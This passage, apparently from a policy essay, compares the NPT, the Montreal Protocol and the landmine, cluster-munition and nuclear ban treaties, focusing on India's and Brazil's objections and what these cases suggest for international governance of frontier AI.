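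Articles IV and VI offered only modest reassurance about the superpowers' intentions, because they required little of either in 1968. The editor's notes to *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* record that British negotiators worried most about NATO's nuclear arrangements and about inspections, and paid relatively little attention to peaceful uses or disarmament. The nuclear powers could easily accept Article VI because it let them decide when and how to carry it out.

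The eight did not get a ban on all tests or a freeze on weapons production. The treaty requires no inspections in the five nuclear-armed states, although all five later accepted some voluntarily. It also contains no promise to defend a state that gives up nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain addressed this outside the treaty, in Security Council resolution 255 of June 1968, which foresaw immediate Council action if a nuclear-armed state attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member. Any of the three could have vetoed that action. Ten years later, each of the five nuclear powers declared when it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but many non-aligned members still wanted stronger guarantees, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*.

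### The vote of June 1968

The superpowers brought a joint draft to the General Assembly in the spring of 1968. Italy and Mexico argued there on behalf of the non-nuclear states, and the superpowers accepted several more amendments. A diplomatic memorandum from the time called these concessions "more apparent than real" and a pretext for hesitant delegations to yield to American and Soviet pressure.

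On 12 June the UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call for its *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil and Burma abstained, while the other five non-aligned members of the Geneva committee voted in favour. Thirteen of the 21 abstentions came from Africa. France, Spain and Portugal also abstained, so the reluctance extended beyond the developing world. The French delegate said that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did.

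Governments' votes on the treaty were a poor guide to whether they would join it. Pakistan and Israel voted for it but have never signed it, which shows that a government could approve of a rule for the world without wanting to be bound by it. France and Burma abstained and then joined in 1992.

### India's two reasons for refusing

India objected in principle to unequal obligations, meaning treaty terms that let some states keep what others must give up. In a 1966 debate at the UN General Assembly, another delegate repeated India's view that "proliferation" covers the multiplication and rapid increase of nuclear weapons as well as their spread to new owners. On this reading, a superpower building its thousandth warhead and a newcomer building its first are both proliferating. A treaty that forbids only the newcomer's warhead therefore addresses half of the problem, and it restrains only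 states that have not yet built nuclear weapons.

India also argued that inspections should apply to every state or to none, and that states should be free to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as mining or digging canals. Its case for peaceful explosions was weak, because a device built for engineering is technically the same as a bomb. The treaty therefore forbids non-nuclear members to build any nuclear explosive device. India's argument about arsenals was much stronger, since the American and Soviet stockpiles were large and the treaty set no limit on them.

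India's other reason for refusing was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The treaty would recognise China as a nuclear power because of that test but require India to give up the means to match it. India explored security guarantees from the other nuclear powers but found none it considered reliable. An official American history of the negotiation, which the State Department released in 2018, has a section titled "Security Assurances and the Indian Problem".

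It is hard to say how much of India's refusal was due to the principle and how much to fear of China. That fear might have kept India out of even a fair treaty, which makes its refusal weaker evidence of unfairness, just as a side payment makes a signature weaker evidence of fairness. But India had helped to write the five principles and had offered terms on which it would accept a treaty. A government determined to refuse any treaty had little need to do either. Brazil made a similar complaint about unequal obligations without having a nuclear-armed rival on its border, so the complaint cannot have been just a cover for fear of China.

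### From the 1974 test to the 2008 exemption

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. The United States had supplied the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The test did not violate the NPT, because India had not signed it, but Canada said the test violated the terms of its help.

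The main exporters of nuclear equipment responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed that, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, they would supply major nuclear items only to countries that placed all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. India refused because its weapons programme needed uninspected plants. A small group of exporters, acting outside the treaty, had made it harder for countries that stayed out of the treaty to buy nuclear technology. Many developing countries inside the treaty also resented the group, because it restricted technology that Article IV seemed to entitle them to.

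India held to its position as the non-proliferation rules became stricter. In 1996 it voted against the treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because the text set no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. In May 1998 it carried out five more nuclear explosions and this time declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan carried out its own tests within weeks. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, defended India's decision in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, which again objected to the unequal obligations in the 1968 treaty.

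The United States then changed its policy. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to work towards civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian from its military facilities and put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent IAEA inspection. It would also continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut Indian reactors' output to about half of capacity, so India had a practical need for the deal.

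The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to approve an exemption for India by consensus, so any of its 45 members could block it. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others held out for stricter conditions. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after the United States lobbied heavily and India publicly reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear testing. Brazil, a member of the group since 1996, joined the consensus.

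Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and tied India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. Critics replied that India had obtained the treaty's main material benefit without giving up its weapons, while states that had disarmed or never armed got nothing extra for their restraint. Both descriptions are accurate, but the critics' point matters more for other treaties. The exemption showed that a rising power might refuse an unequal agreement and later obtain much of what its members had, once one of the sponsors wanted its friendship. India did face 34 years of restricted trade first, and the exemption did not make it a member of the suppliers' group. When India applied in 2016, China objected that it was still outside the NPT.

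### Brazil's route through Argentina

Brazil also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and it distrusted a treaty that permanently fixed the list of nuclear powers. Its ambassador João Augusto de Araújo Castro described the NPT as part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. The sale was subject to IAEA inspection, but the United States tried to stop the parts of the deal that could help Brazil make a bomb.

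From about 1979 the Brazilian armed forces ran a secret nuclear "parallel programme" without international inspection. The navy developed centrifuges to enrich uranium, and the air force dug a shaft about 300 metres deep at Cachimbo in the Amazon that looked suitable for an underground nuclear test. Civilian rule returned in 1985, and the 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft to mark its closure.

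Brazil and Argentina both had enrichment programmes, and each worried about what the other was building. During the 1980s their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants. In July 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. In December 1991 both governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA, under which international inspectors also check all the nuclear material in the two countries.

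Under ABACC, Brazil and Argentina accepted exactly the same duties, an equality the NPT could not offer. The arrangement also removed most of Brazil's practical reason for staying outside the treaty. By the mid-1990s Brazil was already bound by a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, full international inspection and a regional treaty against the weapons. It therefore took on almost no new restrictions when President Fernando Henrique Cardoso's government joined the NPT in September 1998, four months after India's tests. Brazil's Congress approved the step on the understanding that the nuclear powers would carry out Article VI and eliminate their weapons.

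The treaty's terms were no fairer than in 1968. Brazil joined because its own politics had changed and it had already accepted the restrictions that came with membership. Joining did not mean that it considered the treaty fair, as Brazil soon made clear.

In 1997, after inspectors discovered how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Brazil still refuses to accept it. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and its officials argue that ABACC already provides enough assurance. Brazil also has commercial and military reasons. In 2004 it let inspectors see the pipes and valves at its Resende enrichment plant but kept the centrifuges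 behind screens, saying it was protecting their design. Its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel will need special inspection arrangements.

As a result, India now has a limited Additional Protocol in force for its civilian programme even though it is outside the NPT, while Brazil, an NPT member without nuclear weapons, has none.

### Near-universal membership and a complaint that did not end

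The NPT took effect in March 1970 without India, Brazil, France or China. It had 178 parties by 1995, when members had to decide how long to extend it. According to the Acronym Institute, four of the five nuclear powers, their allies and many non-aligned states favoured an indefinite extension, and they prevailed. The non-nuclear states thus gave up the leverage they had from renewal, which Italy had wanted to build into the treaty thirty years earlier. The treaty now has 191 parties. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

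India's absence did little to deter most other governments from signing, because most had no weapons programme to give up and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not start one, whatever they thought of the bargain. The exception was Pakistan, which said it would not sign unless India did. A middle power's refusal can therefore affect its direct rival's decision much more than those of other states.

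President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some credit, but states able to build a bomb also had other reasons not to, including the cost and, for allies such as Japan and West Germany, American protection. The nine still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

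Some of the treaty's members also still make the complaint of 1968 because of those warheads. In a 2025 paper published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Non-Aligned Movement wrote that the nuclear powers' step-by-step approach had failed. In 2017, Brazil and other dissatisfied members helped negotiate a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

NPT members review the treaty about every five years. In New York on 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the immediate cause to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation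 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews.

The old dispute about disarmament continued throughout the conference, though it did not cause this failure. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their rivalry, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from successive drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the weakened passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Afterwards Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said it would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. Brazil, Egypt and Mexico had all signed the 1965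 memorandum.

The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and no member left over the outcome. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that members still voice strong support for the treaty but that their follow-through has been weak. A regime can evidently keep its members for decades while many of them consider it unfair. That perception becomes a problem when the regime needs more from them, such as Brazil's acceptance of stricter inspections.

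### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several current proposals for governing frontier AI would create an "IAEA for AI", an international body that inspects developers much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. India could raise nearly the same objection to some versions that it raised in 1968, that the rules reward whoever moved first. For example, a treaty might let countries that had frontier models on a certain date keep and improve them while barring everyone else from building any. A treaty that required the same tests of every developer, including those in the United States and China, would avoid the worst of this problem, although only a few countries would have frontier models to test.

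Inspection is where the comparison fails most clearly. The IAEA's work rests on bookkeeping, because nuclear material is physical and scarce. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and holds 104 at the end, then 1 kilogram is missing, which may be a measurement error. A gap of 8 kilograms would be alarming, because the IAEA treats about that much as enough for a bomb.

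A trained AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so the inventory checks used to detect missing nuclear material would not detect its theft. Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips used to train models, since these are physical and come from few manufacturers. But a count would not show what the chips are computing, and better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of chips. Any threshold for dangerous computing power will therefore need to be revised often, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be roughly enough for a bomb in twenty years.

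Through ABACC, Brazil and Argentina inspected each other's nuclear programmes before they fully accepted a global treaty. It is a limited model for AI governance, because it worked for two modest programmes whose governments had already decided against building bombs, and because, like the NPT's safeguards, it relies on counting nuclear material.

The politics were also different, because in 1968 both superpowers wanted the treaty. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, the United States feared a world with many nuclear powers, and each could press its own allies to sign. The treaty could start without India and Brazil mainly because the superpowers agreed. An AI plan backed by only one leading power would lack that advantage, and the NPT is little guide to how such a plan would fare if India and Brazil refused.

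## The Montreal Protocol: India and China joined once a fund was agreed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, also required India to limit something that richer countries had long profited from, and India again refused to sign. This time the members rewrote the terms, and India joined less than five years after the treaty was agreed.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in most refrigerators and many aerosol sprays, destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Rich countries made and used most CFCs in the 1980s, but demand in India and China was expected to grow so fast that it could cancel out other countries' cuts.

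### Why the 1987 text satisfied neither country

The Protocol required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. They had taken little part in the early negotiations, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

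Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs, as Pfluger (2010) notes in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. India and China thought that the countries responsible for the damage should pay to stop it. The 1987 text offered them technical help and subsidies but did not specify an amount. A Chinese environmental official conceded that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said it would keep making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was irresistible.

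India and China's bargaining power came from the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals they might use later. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person would have let China's 1.1 billion people use 330,000 tonnes a year, and India's roughly 850 million another 255,000. Together that is about half of what the world produced in 1986, when the two countries used only a small fraction of the total.

At a conference in London in March 1989, China proposed a global fund paid for entirely by industrial countries and asked for free CFC substitutes. India wanted money too, but it cared especially about technology. It had four CFC plants of its own and feared having to buy patented replacements from a few Western companies. Some of those replacements were temporary, so Indian factories might have to convert twice. Indian critics called the arrangement green imperialism.

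India's government also had less support at home for joining than China's did. According to Pfluger, China's environment agency hoped to gain authority by running the phase-out, while India's expected the work to be costly and unpopular. Two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all.

### The London settlement of June 1990

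The Protocol's members met in London on 27–29 June 1990. India and China, which were not yet members, also attended. The members agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs completely by 2000, and they made four arrangements that affected developing countries. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the texts.

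The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of following the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. The text does not name those countries, but *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Jha and Hoffmann) confirms that they were India and China. Industrial countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, and the United States paid a quarter. Seven developing and seven industrial countries run the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

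Developing countries kept their ten-year grace period and gained some protection in case the promised help did not arrive. A government that could not meet its targets for that reason could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members then had to meet and decide what to do before starting non-compliance proceedings against it.

The technology transfer clause took days of heated negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Members must take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". This is weaker than the outright transfer India wanted, because companies owned the patents and their governments would not promise to hand them over.

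The Montreal Protocol required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in January 1993. Members also agreed to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from non-members. They would then consider a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have covered electronics.

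One large contributor, which UNEP's report does not name, said the fund should not set a precedent for other negotiations. The new article on finance therefore states that it does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

At the end of the meeting, India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate promised only to recommend the new text to their governments. China acceded on 14 June 1991. India waited until enough countries had ratified the London amendment for it to take effect, and acceded on 19 June 1992. Its membership began ninety days later, on 17 September, the date a minister gave the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2003).

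Brazil acceded on 19 March 1990, three months before the London meeting, so it negotiated as a member. According to Down To Earth's *Indian report will stir up Copenhagen meet*, Brazil joined India and China in opposing parts of the treaty that developing countries considered discriminatory. It also won a seat on the fund's first executive committee. France and Germany had ratified the treaty in December 1988.

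### The bargain from India's side

In August 1990 the environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, assured the Rajya Sabha (1990) that joining would cost the government nothing because the fund would pay, although manufacturers and users might face some expense. Chatterjee's *After the Copenhagen Conference* compares three estimates of the total cost to India, which varied by a factor of eight. A World Bank paper and a report by British consultants both put the cost at about $300 million if India switched early. For a late switch, the World Bank paper estimated $482 million and the consultants $703 million. An Indian government task force estimated $1.4 billion for an early switch and $2.45 billion for a late one.

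Switching late cost more because consumers would by then own more equipment that needed replacing. In the World Bank paper, consumers' costs rose from $60 million to $350 million. The grace period was therefore worth less to India than it seemed, unless it stopped buying CFC equipment well before the deadline.

India's gain from joining can be written as:

gain = trade kept + payments from the fund − cost of switching

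There seems to be no published estimate of the trade India would have lost by staying out of the protocol, so the table assumes a loss of $200 million for illustration.

| Estimate | Cost of switching | Gain from joining without a fund | Share the fund must pay for India to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank paper or consultants, early switch | about $300m | −$100m | 33% |
| Consultants, late switch | $703m | −$503m | 72% |
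| Task force, early switch | $1,400m | −$1,200m | 86% |
| Task force, late switch | $2,450m | −$2,250m | 92% |

On every estimate, India loses by joining without the fund. If the fund pays the full cost, India gains whatever trade it keeps by joining. The calculation leaves out protection from ultraviolet light because India would have received much of that benefit without joining, as long as other countries made their cuts.

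The money offered in 1990 fell far short of the full cost. *Costs to Developing Countries of Meeting the Terms of the Montreal Protocol* (Markandya, 1990), a study for UNEP, had suggested that the fund would need $240–300 million a year, but the London meeting provided at most $240 million over three years. The extra $80 million for India and China together was less than 6 percent of the task force's lower figure for India alone. India was relying mostly on later contributions, so the protection against non-compliance proceedings was valuable to it. *The will is there, but not the funds* (Down To Earth, 1993) reported that an Indian environment official still described her country's accession as contingent on assistance in 1993.

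Researchers disagree about how much the trade restrictions mattered. Pfluger thinks the payments and the threat of lost trade together outweighed India's objections. The Indian case study edited by Jha and Hoffmann gives the expected money and technology as India's main reason for joining. It gives trade a smaller role because India made its own CFCs and sold most of its CFC products at home. Indian producers did hope to export, since they were building more capacity than the country needed.

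The restrictions probably mattered more elsewhere. Thailand made no CFCs and exported electronics, so staying out of the protocol would have cut off its CFC supply and threatened those exports. It joined in 1989, before the fund existed. South Korea joined in 1992, partly because it exported products containing CFCs. It did so even though it used too much per person to qualify for the grace period that year and had to contribute to the fund.

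The timing of India's accession suits both explanations, the payments and the trade restrictions. The restrictions in the 1987 text had not persuaded India to join, but by June 1992 the ban on exports to non-members was only six months away. The payments were probably the deciding factor, and the approaching ban gave India a reason not to wait much longer.

Since India was promised payment, its accession is weak evidence that it considered the treaty fair. Within months, the government's task force called the Protocol inequitable and proposed that every country have the same limit per person after 2000.

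### What followed

Money reached India slowly. India Environment Portal's *The phase continues* says India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million. It also says industrial countries had moved to bar India's CFC exports to other developing countries, a trade that membership was supposed to protect. But the fund's later budgets were several times the size of its first. The Multilateral Fund lists a budget of $510 million for 1994–96, and members agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–26. In 2000 India secured $82 million to end its production of ozone-depleting chemicals (ACHR News, *India to get $82 million to phase out cfc's*, 2000).

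Access to technology was a more lasting disappointment. Indian makers of foams and aerosols could buy substitutes at reasonable prices, some of them cheaper than CFCs. Refrigerator makers needed a chemical called HFC-134a, and Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* reports that every producer of it held at least one patent that would expire after India's 2010 deadline. The list of payable costs adopted in London included patents and royalties, but the magazine writes that in practice the fund did not cover their high price.

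The treaty nevertheless achieved its aim. In 2009 it became the first UN treaty ratified by every country, and it now has 198 parties, including the EU. By 2011 the parties had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, and developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 percent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

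### India's later schedule under the Kigali Amendment

Many factories had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs. India proposed its own slow timetable. Firstpost's *India's plan for reducing global warming gases would cost less* put the plan's cost to India at 35 percent less than a North American proposal, but India's annual emissions in 2050 would have been more than nine times as high as under the North American proposal.

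The members gave India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states a later schedule than China, Brazil and other developing countries. Indian Employees' *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the government* sets out India's dates.

| | China, Brazil and most developing countries | India's group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
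| Second cut | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

India can postpone its freeze to 2030 if its use of refrigerants grows faster than an agreed rate. It also benefits from its later baseline, because each country's cuts start from its HFC use in the baseline years. If that use grows by 10 percent a year, a baseline four years later is 46 percent higher. This rewards a government for letting use grow until the baseline period ends, which for India is the end of 2026. India ratified the amendment in September 2021.

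### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty could also require latecomers to limit a technology that others had already profited from. The Montreal Protocol's unequal obligations favoured latecomers, because rich countries had to cut first and pay, whereas the NPT's favoured the states that already had weapons. An AI agreement could copy the fund's equal voting or make poorer members' duties depend on the help they receive. Offers of AI training and computing power already resemble side payments.

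A grace period would be harder to copy for AI. Letting India use CFCs in refrigerators for ten more years did limited harm, because CFCs damage the ozone layer gradually and India used few of them. A single dangerous AI model might do its damage within a year, so a delay would suit duties such as reporting better than it would suit safety tests.

Middle powers would also have less leverage than India had in 1990. India already made CFCs and could have built more plants with technology it understood. No middle power has yet trained a frontier model, so a refusal to join would not by itself undermine other countries' restraint. That could change if training became much cheaper, or if a country outside the agreement offered to host data centres for companies seeking to avoid the rules.

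Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the Protocol unless they have affordable side payments backed by a credible threat to restrict trade. Elizabeth DeSombre subtitled her study of the treaty "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". AI lacks some of the features that made the ozone problem unusual. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but frontier AI has no known substitute that offers all the same benefits without the risks. Scientists could also measure the loss of ozone, which was about 5 percent a decade over the middle and higher latitudes. Governments have no comparable measure of the danger from frontier models, and they disagree about how serious it is.

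The chemical companies' interests also differed from those of AI developers. A few large firms dominated CFC production and could expect to sell the substitutes. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, but a developer that agrees to stop training larger models has no replacement product to sell.

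## Treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons made without the great powers

The members of the Montreal Protocol rewrote their treaty until India and China would join. Three groups of governments later instead wrote the weapons treaties they wanted and let the states that objected stay out. These treaties ban antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017).

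All three campaigns began in bodies that decide by consensus, where one objecting state can block a decision. When talks there stalled, the willing governments moved the negotiations elsewhere, worked closely with campaign organisations and adopted rules that let two-thirds of the participants approve a text. Only governments that had publicly endorsed a ban could negotiate the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Those two texts passed without a vote, but the nuclear ban needed one.

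India had already lost to a similar manoeuvre. In August 1996 it blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. India has since preferred to negotiate about weapons in bodies where it has a veto.

### Landmines: fourteen months from Ottawa to Ottawa

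Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, and they can stay active for decades after a war. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts how armies use them. In May 1996 its members agreed by consensus on revised restrictions. Armies would have to make mines detectable and fence or guard most minefields, but they could keep using mines.

That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a total ban to a conference in Ottawa. At the end, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the first draft. Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland also belonged to the core group, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities and activists, lobbied alongside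 them.

The United States joined the last round of talks, in Oslo in September 1997. It asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years and permission to keep antipersonnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals the day before they adopted the treaty. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until they accepted its terms.

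Brazil signed the Mine Ban Treaty on the first day and ratified it in 1999. It had made and exported mines, but by its own account it stopped exporting them in 1984 and producing them in 1989, so the treaty required it to change little. France, Germany, Italy and Spain also joined. Finland and Poland, which both border Russia, were the last EU states to join, in 2012.

India says it wants a world without antipersonnel mines, but that armies first need an affordable alternative for defending long borders. It laid a very large number of these mines along its border with Pakistan during the 2001–02 crisis. It accepts the CCW's restrictions and abstains from the General Assembly's annual vote on a resolution supporting the ban.

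### Cluster munitions: why Brazil stayed out

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and then act like mines. After the CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway announced separate talks. Its partners in the core group were Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban.

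Two clauses of the Convention on Cluster Munitions helped European governments to join. Article 21 lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which NATO members needed because the United States was staying out. The definition also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs over four kilograms, picks out a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. German and French companies already made such artillery shells.

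Brazil objected that the exemption favoured the few countries with advanced arms industries and that Article 21 undermined the ban. It also disliked holding talks outside the CCW. Its objection to the exemption resembles its old complaint about the NPT and has some force, since the definition did exempt expensive European weapons. But a Brazilian company also made and exported cluster rockets, and that interest alone would explain Brazil's absence.

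India took no part in the talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It considers them legitimate weapons and wanted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to regulate them. In 2011 the CCW's members considered a weaker, US-backed agreement that would have banned only munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments, many of them members of the 2008 ban, rejected it. Their opposition was enough to defeat the agreement because the CCW decides by consensus, a rule the ban's supporters had avoided by negotiating outside the CCW.

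### The nuclear ban and its vote

The nuclear ban grew out of three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then led an effort to open negotiations through the General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto.

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, as did Germany and most other NATO members in the EU. China, India and Pakistan abstained. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands cast the vote against. It was the only NATO member to attend, and its government had gone under pressure from its parliament.

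India boycotted the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and said the treaty would not bind it. It wanted a convention negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, with the nuclear-armed states present and with international verification. India's point about verification has merit, because the treaty leaves its members to choose later which authority would check that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed. But the treaty, unlike the NPT, imposes the same ban on all its members, and that was not enough to bring in India once it had nuclear weapons.

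| | Mine ban (1997) | Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Nuclear ban (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | about 110 | 75 |
| India | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Brazil | Member | Outside | Signed in 2017; had not ratified by late 2025 |
| France and Germany | Members | Members | Outside |
| Poland | Left in 2026 | Outside | Outside |
| EU states that are members | 22 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

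Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU states that have joined the nuclear ban treaty, and none of them belongs to NATO. Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but never signed it, and it joined NATO in 2024. The large EU states gave up mines and cluster munitions, which their armies could replace with other weapons, but they would not reject the American nuclear weapons that protect them, and France would not give up its own.

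### What changed in countries that never joined

The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest case that such treaties affect states outside them. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) lists India, the United States, China and Russia among the leading states that did not support these agreements. His 2017 book, summarised in E-International Relations' *Review*, develops the argument that treaties introduce new ideas about acceptable conduct as well as coordinating what their members already want. He found that several non-members had to engage with the norm against mines even though they officially rejected it, and that they had partly adopted it and supported an eventual full ban.

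Mine production is some of the better evidence for this. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists twelve countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty that still make or acquire them, or have not promised to stop, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Much of the fall came from countries that joined the treaty, but Israel and Egypt, which did not join, also say they have stopped.

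Legal landmine exports had almost ended by the late 1990s, and India has had a moratorium on them since 1996. The treaty was not the only cause, since the American moratorium dates from 1992. Campaigners were already active by then, so landmines may have been stigmatized before the treaty banned them.

According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, four non-member governments used mines between mid-2024 and October 2025. Russia and Myanmar used them extensively, and Iran and North Korea used them along their borders. The other 27 non-members apparently did not, though most were not at war. Armed groups also laid mines in ten member states. The treaty binds governments, which can try to enforce its rules on these groups only through their own criminal law.

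The United States followed the ban most closely in its stated policy. In June 2022 President Joe Biden's administration promised not to export antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone outside the Korean Peninsula do what the treaty forbids. The United States thus used a treaty it had refused to sign to define its own conduct. It was also the largest donor to mine clearance and related work in 2024. In November 2024, despite its 2022 promise, the administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

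President Donald Trump's administration dropped the earlier limits in 2025. The 2026 edition of the *Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports evidence that American forces may have used the GATOR system to scatter antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. GATOR normally mixes antivehicle and antipersonnel mines, a combination the United States had tried to exempt in Oslo.

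The ban on cluster munitions has a similar record. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. In July 2023, the United States began sending its old stocks to Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain, which had all joined the treaty, publicly opposed using the weapon, but the deliveries continued. Russia had used cluster munitions heavily since its invasion in 2022, and Ukraine used them too. Neither country belongs to the treaty.

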